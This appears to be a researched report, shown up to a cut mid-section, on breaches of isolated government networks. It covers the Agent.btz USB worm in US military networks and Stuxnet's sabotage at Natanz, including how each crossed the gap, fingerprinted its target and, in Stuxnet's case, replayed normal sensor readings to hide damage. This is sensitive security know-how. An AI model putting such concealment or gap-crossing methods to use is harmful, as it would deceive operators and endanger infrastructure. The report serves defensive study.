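# Intrusions into Air-Gapped Government Networks and What They Show About Isolation

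## What an air gap is and what a breach can show

An air gap is the absence of any network link between a computer or network and the internet, or any other network its owner trusts less. Governments use air gaps, and weaker kinds of separation that are often called air gaps, to protect military plans, intelligence and industrial machinery. Banks, hospitals and power companies use them too. The reasoning is that an attacker on another continent cannot log in to a machine that no cable or radio signal reaches.

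An air gap does not always work. Between 2008 and 2026, attackers infected, stole data from or sabotaged several government systems whose owners had cut them off from the internet. The victims include the US military, Iran's nuclear programme, South Korea's armed forces and an embassy in Belarus. The public record has much better evidence on how the attackers got across than on how often to expect such breaches.

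### Degrees of isolation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the usual technical definition, under which two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data moves between them "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. According to the entry *air gap (2)* in AKIT, an Estonian security dictionary, the US government's glossary for national security systems had the same wording in 2015.

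Read literally, that definition doesn't cover wireless links. In 2022, on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum (an industry body that sets rules for website certificates), Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that anything called air-gapped should offer a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation. This is a good test, and many systems called air-gapped fail it. Vendors stretch the term furthest. IBM's *What is an air gap?* extends it to backups that a customer sends to a cloud provider, though it rates these as less secure than physically air-gapped ones.

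"Isolated network" is a safer general term because it covers any network that its owner keeps apart from the internet, whether by a true air gap or something weaker. Government systems come in roughly three forms, and the documented cases are spread across them.

The strictest air gap isolates a single machine, or a few machines cabled only to each other. People carry data to them by hand on removable media, such as USB drives and discs. GoldenJackal, an espionage group of unclear affiliation, stole from isolated machines at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021 and at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Ruby Jumper, a set of tools carried on USB drives, also crosses gaps of this kind. The target of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at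 Natanz, was probably isolated this way too. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes industrial controllers that engineers often program from Windows computers with no connection to the internet or even to the plant's own internal network.

A closed military network, by contrast, may have thousands of terminals in many buildings, with its own email and web pages. Its machines are connected only to each other, so an intruder at one terminal may be able to reach many more. South Korea's military intranet, which attackers breached in 2016, was a network of this type. The case of the infected USB drives in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force also involved a large organisation with many computers, rather than one sealed room.

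The third form is a closed network that its owner has connected to other networks through guarded gateways, known in the trade as cross-domain solutions. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* defines these as controlled interfaces for moving information, by hand or automatically, between networks with different security levels. A well-built one blocks everything by default and passes only data that matches rules set in advance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Some include a data diode, a device that lets data flow one way only.

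SIPRNet, the main US military network for information classified as secret, is the best-known example, with around half a million users. DoD's *Secret IP* describes a central gateway through which SIPRNet exchanges information with outside networks, and the DoD Office of Inspector General lists firewalls, access tokens, locks and guards among the safeguards at its many access points. By Shirey's definition, such a network has no air gap. This matters for the history of air-gap breaches because Agent.btz, the worm that usually heads the list, got into large closed networks rather than unplugged machines when it infected classified US military systems in 2008.

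Gateways are also common. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, reported that one guard product was running 734 threads of traffic on 73 systems worldwide in September 2015.

### Why data still crosses

A network that exchanged nothing with the outside would soon be of little use. Users have to bring in intelligence reports, maps and messages, and send out orders and analysis. The Australian list of common uses for gateways includes passing fixed-format messages between government and military systems, moving business files into and out of isolated systems, and importing bulk operational data into a classified network.

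Software needs updates as well. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that an administrator of an air-gapped system has to download these elsewhere and install them by hand. Because this is slow, updates tend to fall behind. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, has warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits. Industrial equipment also needs maintenance, which can bring in contractors with their own laptops and drives.

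The people who cross the gap are administrators, ordinary users and visiting engineers, nearly all of them doing their jobs. An attacker only needs to infect something that one of them will carry. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists the main ways in: removable media, configuration errors, deceived staff, disloyal insiders, and supply-chain attacks, which arrive inside hardware, software or an update that the victim trusts. Insiders can steal data without malware. According to Guri, Edward Snowden reportedly took classified documents from the US National Security Agency by downloading them onto portable storage.

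### The six steps of an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fifteen goals. Six of these goals are enough to follow an attack on an isolated network. The descriptions below draw on longer definitions of the same goals from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

1. **Entry.** The attacker gets a first foothold. On an ordinary network this might be a deceptive email or a flaw in a public web server. Across an air gap, something or someone has to bring the malware in.
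2. **Running code.** A malicious file does nothing until a computer executes it. ESET (2021) found three ways this happens on air-gapped machines: a software flaw runs the file automatically, a user opens what looks like a document or an installer, or a person with physical access runs it on purpose.
3. **Spreading to the target.** The first computer infected is often not the one that matters, so the malware has to move through the network to find it.
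4. **Receiving commands.** The command channel is the path by which an attacker sends instructions to malware already in place. It normally runs over the internet, disguised as everyday traffic.
5. **Getting data out.** This is exfiltration, and ordinary intruders often do it over the command channel.
6. **Causing an effect.** The attacker alters, interrupts or destroys data or equipment.

A true air gap makes the first step harder and removes the normal route for the fourth and fifth. It does much less to stop an intruder from running code and spreading, because both happen entirely inside the network. If the machines there are behind on their updates, those two steps may even be easier than on an ordinary office network.

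Few attacks need all six. An attack meant to steal files can skip the last but still needs exfiltration, because a spy can't use files that remain on the victim's network. The return path might be the same USB drive on its way back, something an employee carries out, or the outbound side of a gateway. It could in principle be a covert channel, which sends data through something not meant to carry it, such as radio emissions, heat, sound or light. Guri regards getting data out of a disconnected network as harder than getting malware in.

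Guarded gateways restrict the return path but do not close it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists as a threat an attacker who passes malware up into the sensitive network so that it can leak data back down. It also concedes that a gateway handling complex file types is unlikely to stop leaks entirely. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so the gateway can only reduce how much gets through.

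Attackers can often steal data without sending the malware commands, though. About half of the toolkits that ESET examined could only send data out. Their malware arrived with a list of things to look for, which the attackers could not change once the malware was inside.

Sabotage can even do without both commands and exfiltration if the attackers know enough in advance. Symantec concluded that Stuxnet's makers built everything needed for sabotage into the program because the target computer was unlikely to have outbound internet access. Symantec describes its attack scenario as speculation based on the malware's technical features, so the motive is an inference even if the design is not. In the same scenario, the attackers would first have needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or earlier malware may have stolen. Sabotage that sends no data out of the network may therefore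 still depend on an earlier theft that did.

A data diode that lets data in but not out stops theft over that link, but it doesn't stop malware already programmed to cause damage. If the owner reverses the diode, malware can no longer enter over that link, but secrets can leave.

Malware that carries data both ways across an air gap usually comes as a toolkit, a set of parts built to work together on the two sides. ESET and some others call this a "framework". ESET divides these toolkits into two types according to who carries the data.

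A connected toolkit starts on a computer with internet access, typically one belonging to someone who also works with the isolated network. When a USB drive is plugged in, the malware copies itself onto it. When the user then plugs the drive into the isolated machine, a second component runs there, gathers files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the first computer, the malware sends the files to the attacker. More capable versions also carry commands from the attacker to the isolated machine. The user moves the data unknowingly, and the attacker can be anywhere.

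An offline toolkit uses no internet-connected computer. A person on site prepares the drive, gets it into the isolated machine and brings the data out. ESET found these toolkits to be rarer. They are presumably riskier to use, since somebody has to be there.

### What the known cases can prove

Everything public about these attacks comes from the ones that somebody discovered and then chose to disclose. Both filters are severe.

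Security companies find new malware largely through telemetry, the reports that their software sends back from customers' computers. Isolated computers send none, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. Several of the toolkits it studied had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Three of the seventeen it counted are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a sample of them. Symantec's count of about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010 also left out any computer behind a true air gap, because its method could register only machines that could contact the attackers' servers.

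The blind spot probably skews the sample as well as shrinking it. A connected toolkit leaves traces on an ordinary computer, where security software may notice them, while an offline toolkit need never touch such a computer. Offline toolkits may therefore look rare partly because of where researchers are able to look. ESET's definition of air-gap malware also skews the sample, because it requires a hidden channel that carries data back to the attacker. The definition excludes a program that crossed the gap and wrecked a machine but sent nothing back, which should temper ESET's finding that every known toolkit was designed for espionage.

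Governments also have good reasons to keep quiet about an intruder in a classified network, one being that an announcement would reveal to the intruder what the defenders know. Failed attempts are even less likely to become public. If a scanner at the door catches an infected drive, isolation has worked, but almost nobody outside the building will ever hear of it.

No one outside government knows how many isolated networks exist, so researchers cannot calculate a breach rate from public information, however carefully they study the cases. Suppose, for illustration, that there were twenty known breaches in the eighteen years from 2008 to 2026. If the world had 200 comparable isolated networks, that would be one breach for every 180 years of a network's operation. With 20,000 networks, it would be one for every 18,000 years. If nine in ten breaches went undiscovered, both intervals would be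 ten times too long. There is not enough public evidence to determine which of these situations is closest to the truth.

It does support a weaker claim about the resources an attacker needs. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. It adds that the only known makers of toolkits for the purpose are advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who often work for states. This is some comfort to a hospital, but much less to a defence ministry, because those groups are its likely enemies.

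One well-documented breach is enough to prove that a given route across an air gap exists, and a recovered malware sample lets analysts work out what the code could do. Even with a sample, the evidence that the malware ran on a particular network, and of what data it took, often comes from officials' statements or press reports. Analysts usually have to infer who sent it, and ESET describes some of these attributions as speculative or controversial.

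These limits matter to governments that may have to decide whether to isolate an advanced AI project. A state has an obvious reason to do so, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. Saboteurs might also target the computers that hold them. But a project behind a true air gap has to give up cloud-connected AI defences, which detect or repair problems using a live link to a provider's servers. What does the record of breaches imply for a state AI project that isolates itself and goes without these defences?

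## The 2008 Agent.btz infection of US military networks

The public record of breached government networks starts with Agent.btz, a fairly ordinary worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2008 it spread by USB drive into classified networks of the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon admitted at the time that some of its computers were infected, but it kept the details secret for nearly two years. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed some of them in his *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

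Lynn wrote only a few paragraphs about the infection. Others have since filled the gaps with guesses, some of which are now repeated as fact.

### From a laptop to the classified networks

According to Lynn, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm loaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which was directing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It then spread undetected on unclassified and classified systems. The Pentagon's press service repeated the admission about classified networks in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), so that part of the account is official.

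A month later, at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn described the crossing a little differently, saying it happened when a thumb drive transferred data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

The two accounts are compatible if the worm entered the unclassified network through the laptop and a drive in routine use then carried it to the classified one. They could also describe a single event. In either case, the crossing looks like normal work, in which someone carried files they needed from a less sensitive network to a more sensitive one. A worm that arrived this way bypassed SIPRNet's guarded gateways, so they could not inspect it.

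Lynn did not name the base or the person. In the popular version of the story, foreign spies scattered infected drives in a car park and waited for a soldier to pick one up. CBS News broadcast a similar account in November 2009, in which the security analyst James Lewis suggested that spies had left infected drives where US personnel were likely to find them. CBS presented this as Lewis's belief. In 2014, Securelist, the research site of the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky, quoted a later retelling that included the car park. Kaspersky's researcher said he did not know how accurate it was and had heard several other versions.

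The car-park story is best treated as a guess, since everything Lynn said on the record could be true even if nobody planted a drive. By late November 2008 the worm had been circulating for months on US computers outside government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. A soldier could have brought it in by accident on a drive that had been plugged into an infected home computer.

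### How the worm spread and what it recorded

Agent.btz relied on autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a drive as soon as the user plugged the drive in. According to MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), the worm copied itself onto any removable drive connected to an infected computer and added a small file with an instruction to run the copy. When someone plugged the drive into a second computer, Windows read the file and loaded the worm, which then infected the next drive connected to that computer.

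The worm used a convenience feature built into Windows, so it could infect a computer without exploiting a software flaw or requiring the user to open a document or click on anything. The classified and unclassified networks ran the same operating system, so the same drive could infect both.

Once running, the worm recorded the user's name, the computer's network addresses and the addresses of the servers the computer relied on, and saved them in lightly scrambled form. It also created a file called thumb.dd on every connected USB drive to store information about the computer and a log of its own activity.

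That file is the part of the design that matters most for an isolated network. Kaspersky's researcher described it as a container for data that the worm could not send to its operators directly over the internet. If someone later plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm there copied the container. An infected computer with internet access could therefore end up holding details of a machine without it. The published description covers only the copying, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the worm would then have sent the file onward.

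Agent.btz therefore worked like a crude connected toolkit, with the same program on both sides of the air gap. Later toolkits, such as those of GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper, divide the work between specialised parts.

### Discovery and Operation Buckshot Yankee

The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD* dates the event to October 2008. Lynn would not discuss how the defenders found the worm, but its behaviour suggests how they could have. It tried to download an encrypted file from a fixed internet address. Anyone watching the traffic on a classified network could notice repeated requests of that kind, because programs there have little reason to look for an address on the public internet and the requests would probably fail. On an office network, they would be hard to spot among thousands of similar requests.

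Within weeks, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Bush and Defense Secretary Robert Gates on the infection. Strategic Command, which then oversaw the military's cyber defences, raised the alert level for military networks.

In public, Pentagon officials acknowledged that the worm had infected some of their systems but did not say whether it could have affected critical ones, according to Route Fifty's *Malware targets U.S. military computers* (2008). Unnamed defence officials had already told the Los Angeles Times that it had got into at least one highly protected classified network and affected computers in combat zones. Lynn's article later confirmed the first of those claims.

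The military's clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go effort, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), which drew on conversations with people who had worked on it. That was a long time for such a simple worm. Security companies already knew the family it belonged to, SillyFDC, which Symantec had given its lowest risk rating in 2007. Administrators could stop the worm spreading by switching off autorun or banning the drives.

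Much of the trouble was that the military did not know what computers it had. Lynn estimated that it had about 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices across dozens of countries. General Kevin Chilton, who headed Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how users had set them up, and "couldn't get an answer in over a month". One infected drive left in a drawer could also restart an outbreak on a network that a team had just cleaned. An officer who took part told Shachtman that the scary part was how fast the worm spread and how hard it was to respond.

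Strategic Command could not get a simple count of infected computers either, so any precise figure for the US military is suspect. The large figures in circulation that can be traced count something else. *Agent.BTZ Spyware Hit Europe Hard after U.S. Military Attack*, Finkle's report for Reuters, gives an estimate by Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, that the worm had infected at least 400,000 computers across Russia and Europe. Raiu based this on detections by Kaspersky's antivirus software, which do not show how many machines were infected at Central Command.

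The operation improved the military's defences inside its networks. It sped up the introduction of the Host-Based Security System, which looks for threats on individual computers, and made security training and software updates mandatory. Commanders also began to take responsibility for network security, which they had previously left to system administrators.

The infection also helped to produce US Cyber Command, though it probably only hastened a reorganisation that was coming anyway. In June 2009, Gates ordered the military to merge its scattered cyber task forces into one command, which began work in May 2010. Lynn's article attributes the merger to the growing scale of the work. According to Shachtman, senior officers were already considering such a step before November 2008, and Buckshot Yankee gave it a strong push.

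### The ban on removable media

In November 2008, the commander of Strategic Command suspended the use of memory sticks, thumb drives and camera memory cards. The order covered the Defense Department's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator drone virus* (2011). Shachtman dates the end of the general ban to February 2010.

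The military had come to depend on these devices. The Los Angeles Times reported that many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan carried information they needed on flash drives worn on lanyards. An official told the paper that the ban made it harder to share information in the war zones, and that this showed how serious the Pentagon thought the infection was.

Users still needed to move files. US Air Forces Central, the Air Force's arm in the Middle East, told them to use CDs, DVDs or floppy disks, and to scan the CDs and DVDs for viruses first. It prohibited iPods, e-book readers and games consoles as well as thumb drives, because any device with storage and a USB plug could be used in the same way. Users could still use external hard drives if they obtained a waiver. At Air Mobility Command, a Colonel Polley recommended discs, government-approved hard drives or email. The colonel, whose own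 family had put away its thumb drives, acknowledged that giving them up was hard.

Discs have one advantage over thumb drives, because a finished disc that nobody can rewrite can't pick up an infection from the computers it is used in. But if the computer that burns the disc is infected, the disc can be too, and the scan then has to recognise the malware.

The Air Force was slow to allow flash drives again even after the general ban ended. In a statement carried by DefenceTalk, one of its colonels, Donovan Routsis, warned airmen not to expect to buy a drive and start using it. Any future policy would allow the devices only for mission-critical work and under strict management.

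An infection in 2011 illustrates such work. On 15 September the Air Force found malware on ground computers that supported drone flights from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. It had reportedly spread through removable hard drives that crews used to load map updates, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune. Someone has to bring current maps to these computers, and a ban that left crews without them would have interfered with the mission it was meant to protect, which helps explain why exceptions survived.

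The Creech malware seems to have been minor. Space Command described it as a common type of nuisance and said the affected system was separate from the one pilots used to fly the aircraft. F. E. Warren Air Force Base gave a more alarming account, saying that the virus recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying missions, and treated flash media only as a possible cause. The base credited the Host-Based Security System with detecting the virus. If this account is right, the defences that Buckshot Yankee had sped up worked, but people were still carrying drives between systems despite the ban.

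### Whether the attackers could use it

On an unclassified computer with internet access, Agent.btz could open a backdoor, fetch new code and send data to a server abroad. Inside the classified networks, it had two possible ways to communicate.

One possible route between the worm and its operators was through whatever links the classified networks had to the outside. Shachtman described the connections from SIPRNet and from JWICS, the top-secret network, to the public internet as extremely thin. His colleagues at *Wired* had argued that without such links, intruders could not have exploited the backdoor or even known that the worm had reached Central Command. The argument is a good one, but some links did exist, and it isn't publicly known whether they would have passed the worm's traffic. A gateway that blocks everything by default should have stopped it.

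The other way was the drive, which could have worked even across a complete air gap, but it was slow and gave the attackers little control. They had to wait for someone to carry an infected drive from a classified computer back to an infected computer on the internet. The container on the drive held system details and activity logs, which would help an intruder map a network but are much less sensitive than war plans. Neither MITRE nor Kaspersky describes any means of sending commands inward by drive. The attackers could have released a new version of the worm and hoped that it got in, but they could hardly have controlled where it went.

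The public evidence therefore suggests that live control of classified machines was unlikely, though small amounts of technical information may have been carried out on removable drives. Consistent with this, Lynn wrote that the worm created a foothold from which data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", but did not write that any had been. An officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had taken, whether it got out, and who received it.

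Lewis went much further on CBS News, claiming that the intruders could read documents and interfere with things as if they were part of the American command. If this was true anywhere, it was probably true on Central Command's unclassified systems, where the backdoor had an internet connection. Lynn also mentioned that adversaries had taken thousands of files from US networks and those of allies and contractors, including weapons blueprints and operational plans, but he was referring to intrusions in general. Nobody has publicly shown that Agent.btz removed any classified documents.

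Isolation did not keep the worm out or stop it from spreading, but it seems to have considerably limited what its operators could gain. This was probably little comfort to the defenders in 2008, who had a foreign program on secret networks during two wars and could not tell what it had done.

### Who was behind it

Lynn wrote flatly that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, but some of the people who fought the worm doubted this. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, "But who knows?" The doubters reasonably argued that an intelligence service trying to get into the US military's secret networks would hardly choose a variant of a worm that antivirus companies already knew and considered almost harmless.

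When Shachtman raised this with Lynn, he stood by his claim that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but declined to give evidence. He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but thought this strengthened the case for a new strategy, since even a weak tool had compromised the networks. He was right about that, but it doesn't answer the doubters, because the networks would have been just as weak if the worm had arrived by chance. Lynn was promoting the strategy at the time, and told Shachtman that he had disclosed the incident to draw attention to it.

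Suspicion has mostly fallen on Russia. In 2011 a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that experts inside and outside the US government strongly suspected Russian intelligence, though they did not explain why. It also quoted Jeffrey Carr, a consultant on Russian and Chinese cyber operations, who had seen signs that one sample was created in China. Carr did not think this ruled out Russia, because a Russian operator would have good reason to use malware from another country.

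Securelist concluded that the technical links between Agent.btz and Turla, an espionage campaign that other researchers had connected to Russian special services, were not strong enough to show a common origin. Turla used the same log file names as Agent.btz and encrypted its logs with the same key, but analysts had published that key in 2008, so anybody could have copied it.

In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security publicly attributed Agent.btz to Russia's intelligence services in a joint report on Russian hacking. This makes Russian authorship most likely, but it leaves open whether anyone aimed the worm at Central Command. A Russian service could have written it and released it widely, and it could have reached Central Command by chance.

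The worm's spread is compatible with untargeted infection. In 2011 Kaspersky's software detected it on the computers of 63,021 users in 147 countries, 24,111 of them in Russia. Kaspersky presumably has an unusually large share of its customers there, but the figures still show a worm that spread wherever USB drives carried it. However, Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security company F-Secure said that the worm first turned up in 2008 in the military network of a European NATO state, according to a 2014 Reuters report carried by Dawn. Infections in two Western militaries in one year might suggest targeting, but they might also just reflect how much soldiers use USB drives. Only the Pentagon's unpublished forensics could settle the question.

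The doubters' version is in some ways worse for a government considering isolation, because it would mean that a cheap, undirected worm got into the secret networks of the world's best-funded military. ESET's judgement that air gaps are expensive to breach may still be right, since the infected US networks were not all strictly air-gapped. The expensive part is probably getting useful information out, because getting in may need little more than a common worm and a busy user.

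### The worm after 2008

Agent.btz persisted after the operation against it. In 2011 an official at the Department of Homeland Security told Reuters that new and better versions kept appearing and that the problem had never been limited to government computers. The official would not say which networks had them or how much damage they had done. In the same report, Anup Ghosh, a former Pentagon research scientist who then ran a security company, said the worm was hard to get rid of because it downloaded new code, which kept changing the signature that antivirus programs look for.

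This trick needs an internet connection. A copy inside a closed network cannot refresh itself this way, so a scanner with an up-to-date list should eventually catch it. But that list, like other updates, is likely to reach a closed network late.

The number of infections fell quickly after that. Kaspersky counted 30,923 affected users in 2012 and 13,832 in 2013. Newer versions of Windows had long since closed the autorun route, so the remaining victims were presumably running old or unpatched machines. Parts of the code lasted longer. Intezer's 2017 analysis, *New Variants of Agent.BTZ/ComRAT Found*, compared the first version with the latest and found in both an almost identical function for recognising the thumb.dd files that the worm leaves on drives.

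Red October, a separate and far more sophisticated espionage operation, had a component from 2010 or 2011 that searched USB drives for files of data that Agent.btz had collected years earlier. Kaspersky's researcher saw no proof of a shared author and thought that Red October's makers may just have wanted to use data that someone else had stolen. He estimated that tens of thousands of drives worldwide still carried the files. Anyone with the published key could presumably read them, so details that the worm had copied from an isolated computer could reach people who had no part in the original attack.

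## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz

Agent.btz reached secret networks but, as far as anyone has shown, did little there. Stuxnet was built for the harder task of breaking machinery at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the program had to work there largely on its own. This makes Stuxnet the most important case for judging isolation as a defence against sabotage.

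VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Two years later, David Sanger of the *New York Times* drew on officials' accounts to describe it as part of an American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation. Stuxnet's capabilities are well established because analysts have taken its code apart. The damage it did is inferred from international inspectors' figures, and accounts of who carried it into the plant come mostly from unnamed intelligence sources.

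### A plant used to breakages

The Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. At the time of the attack, each cascade consisted of 164 centrifuges piped together in 15 stages. Iran's first model, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design obtained through the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan. The German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably and instead built centrifuges faster than they broke. Valves cut off any machine that began to vibrate, and engineers replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running.

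This was ideal cover for a saboteur, since a few more broken centrifuges would look like more of the usual trouble.

Small industrial computers called Siemens controllers operated the valves and motors. Engineers program them with Siemens software called Step 7, often by plugging a laptop into the controller. An attacker who infected the right laptop could therefore reach a controller that had no network connection.

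Stuxnet came in two main forms. The earlier one, version 0.5, was in circulation by November 2007 and interfered with gas pressure. The later versions, the first dating from June 2009, interfered with the speed of the centrifuges.

### Getting across the gap

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that version 0.5 spread only inside Step 7 project files, the folders in which engineers keep their controller programs. It could infect a computer only if someone opened an infected project there and the computer had the Siemens software. Langner concludes that an attacker had to install this version by hand, most likely on an engineer's laptop, or give someone a USB stick containing an infected file.

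The 2009 version could copy itself onto USB drives and across local networks. Langner takes this change as a sign that the attackers had lost access to people allowed into the plant, or that outside firms they could not reach directly had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack.

The attackers seem to have started with organisations near the target. Each copy of the later versions of Stuxnet logged the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers hit one of the five in three separate waves. If the clocks were right, the worm infected one computer only 12 hours after its makers compiled it, so they must have had a quick way of reaching at least one victim.

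Langner thinks Stuxnet got in through the five contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's but who had good reason to connect laptops to its most critical systems. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggested that Natanz staff might have brought it in from their own infected computers. Both routes are plausible, and nobody has publicly identified the drive or laptop that carried it in.

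The best-known way Stuxnet spread was through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. A malicious shortcut on a USB drive could run the malware as soon as a user opened the folder containing it. Microsoft had no patch until August 2010, so even fully updated computers were vulnerable. But Stuxnet's makers added this method only in March 2010, and the centrifuges that Stuxnet is supposed to have destroyed had broken by the end of January. If Stuxnet broke them, it got in by an older method. The June 2009 version used a variation on autorun, as Agent.btz had. The shortcut flaw probably did more to make Stuxnet famous than to damage the centrifuges, since the March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec traced.

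### The Dutch-recruited agent

Two press investigations describe a more direct route. In September 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to their intelligence sources, he posed as a mechanic for a front company, got into Natanz several times, supplied details about its systems and helped get the malware in by USB drive. In January 2024 Modderkolk published a longer investigation in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, in which he named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, and linked the delivery to a water pump installed at the plant. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009.

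The two reports agree that the Dutch service supplied a man with access, but they differ on his nationality, a major discrepancy. Both depend heavily on anonymous sources, and no government has confirmed either. The pump is the least convincing detail. Version 0.5 needed a Windows computer running Siemens software, so a pump alone could not have delivered it. A laptop, drive or project file must have gone in with the pump or separately.

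A Dutch-recruited agent was probably involved, but exactly what he carried is unknown. An agent's involvement would fit the technical record quite well. The version that needed someone's help to get in dates from 2007, and the version that spread unaided appeared five months after van Sabben's death, though the timing could easily be a coincidence.

### Working without instructions

Inside an organisation, the later versions spread through shared folders, Step 7 projects and flaws in Windows until they reached a computer used to program controllers. Symantec thinks the worm spread mostly over the local network, then travelled by USB drive to a machine that was never connected to an untrusted network.

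The attackers had a command channel, but only to infected computers with internet access. Stuxnet could update the others over a local network. When two infected computers connected, they compared versions, and the one with the older copy received the newer one. A single drive carrying the latest version could therefore update every infected machine inside the plant. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 had a similar mechanism, which let its makers send new code but gave them no detailed control.

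Press accounts had described officials debating whether to stop the operation, but Langner points out that they lacked the means. Once the malicious code was on a controller, nothing in Stuxnet could switch it off remotely. Stuxnet's makers could only set end dates in advance. Version 0.5, for instance, was set to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. In August 2010 Iran blocked the worm's connections to its command servers, but this had no effect on the controllers.

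The attackers presumably wanted to know whether the sabotage was working, and they did not need the malware to find out, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported every quarter on how many cascades at Natanz were running. The logs inside each copy of the malware may also have helped, since a contractor's infected computer would send back some details about itself if it later went online. Langner suspects that the attackers used this to learn about the contractors' other clients, possibly including secret nuclear sites.

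The same contractors spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz, on laptops and drives that they connected to the systems of other clients, whose "local" networks often extended abroad through private links. Langner shows that it could not have escaped through an engineer's laptop connected to an infected controller, as a popular story has it, because the code on a controller could not infect a computer. Symantec saw infected computers in more than 155 countries. This spread led to the operation's discovery, without which it might have gone on for longer.

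### Recognising one plant

Stuxnet could not receive instructions from outside the isolated network, so its code had to identify the target. The speed attack began only if a particular model of Siemens controller was connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. The motors also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, or cycles a second. The code then monitored the motors for about 13 days before changing their speed.

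The pressure attack checked its target more strictly. It read the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors, and looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades in a module and 15 stages in a cascade. Its code also listed the number of centrifuges in each stage, from two at one end to 24 in the tenth. This is the layout at Natanz. The code scored the cascades that matched and attacked the six that scored best.

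Someone had to supply the attackers with this information. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found that even the IAEA did not know which frequency converters the plant used, and that Iran had never let inspectors look closely at its control equipment. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about it than the inspectors did. Langner also suggested that their source had very detailed knowledge of the plant.

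If spying malware supplied the plans, it may have resembled Duqu. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes Duqu as a program related to Stuxnet that attackers used to look for design documents at makers of industrial systems. Analysts found it only after Stuxnet, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how the Natanz plans were stolen.

The attackers also needed somewhere to test the malware. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers, worked for perhaps six months and had a copy of the plant's control hardware. Langner argues that they must also have had a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because an empty centrifuge responds quite differently to changes in speed and pressure. The attackers stole digital certificates from two companies so that Windows would accept parts of the malware as legitimate drivers.

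Isolation did not prevent the sabotage, but it made the attack more work and more likely to fail if the plant changed. An attacker with a live connection can adapt to such changes, which Stuxnet's pressure attack could not do. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of stages and centrifuges in a cascade, a change that would have made the pressure attack useless.

### How it broke centrifuges and hid the fact

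The pressure attack first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back to the control room in a loop. While the loop played, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. It left the feed stage, where gas enters, fully open, so gas kept flowing in and had no way out. The plant had exhaust valves to release excess pressure, but Langner believes the malware kept them shut by throwing off the calibration of the sensors that should have triggered them.

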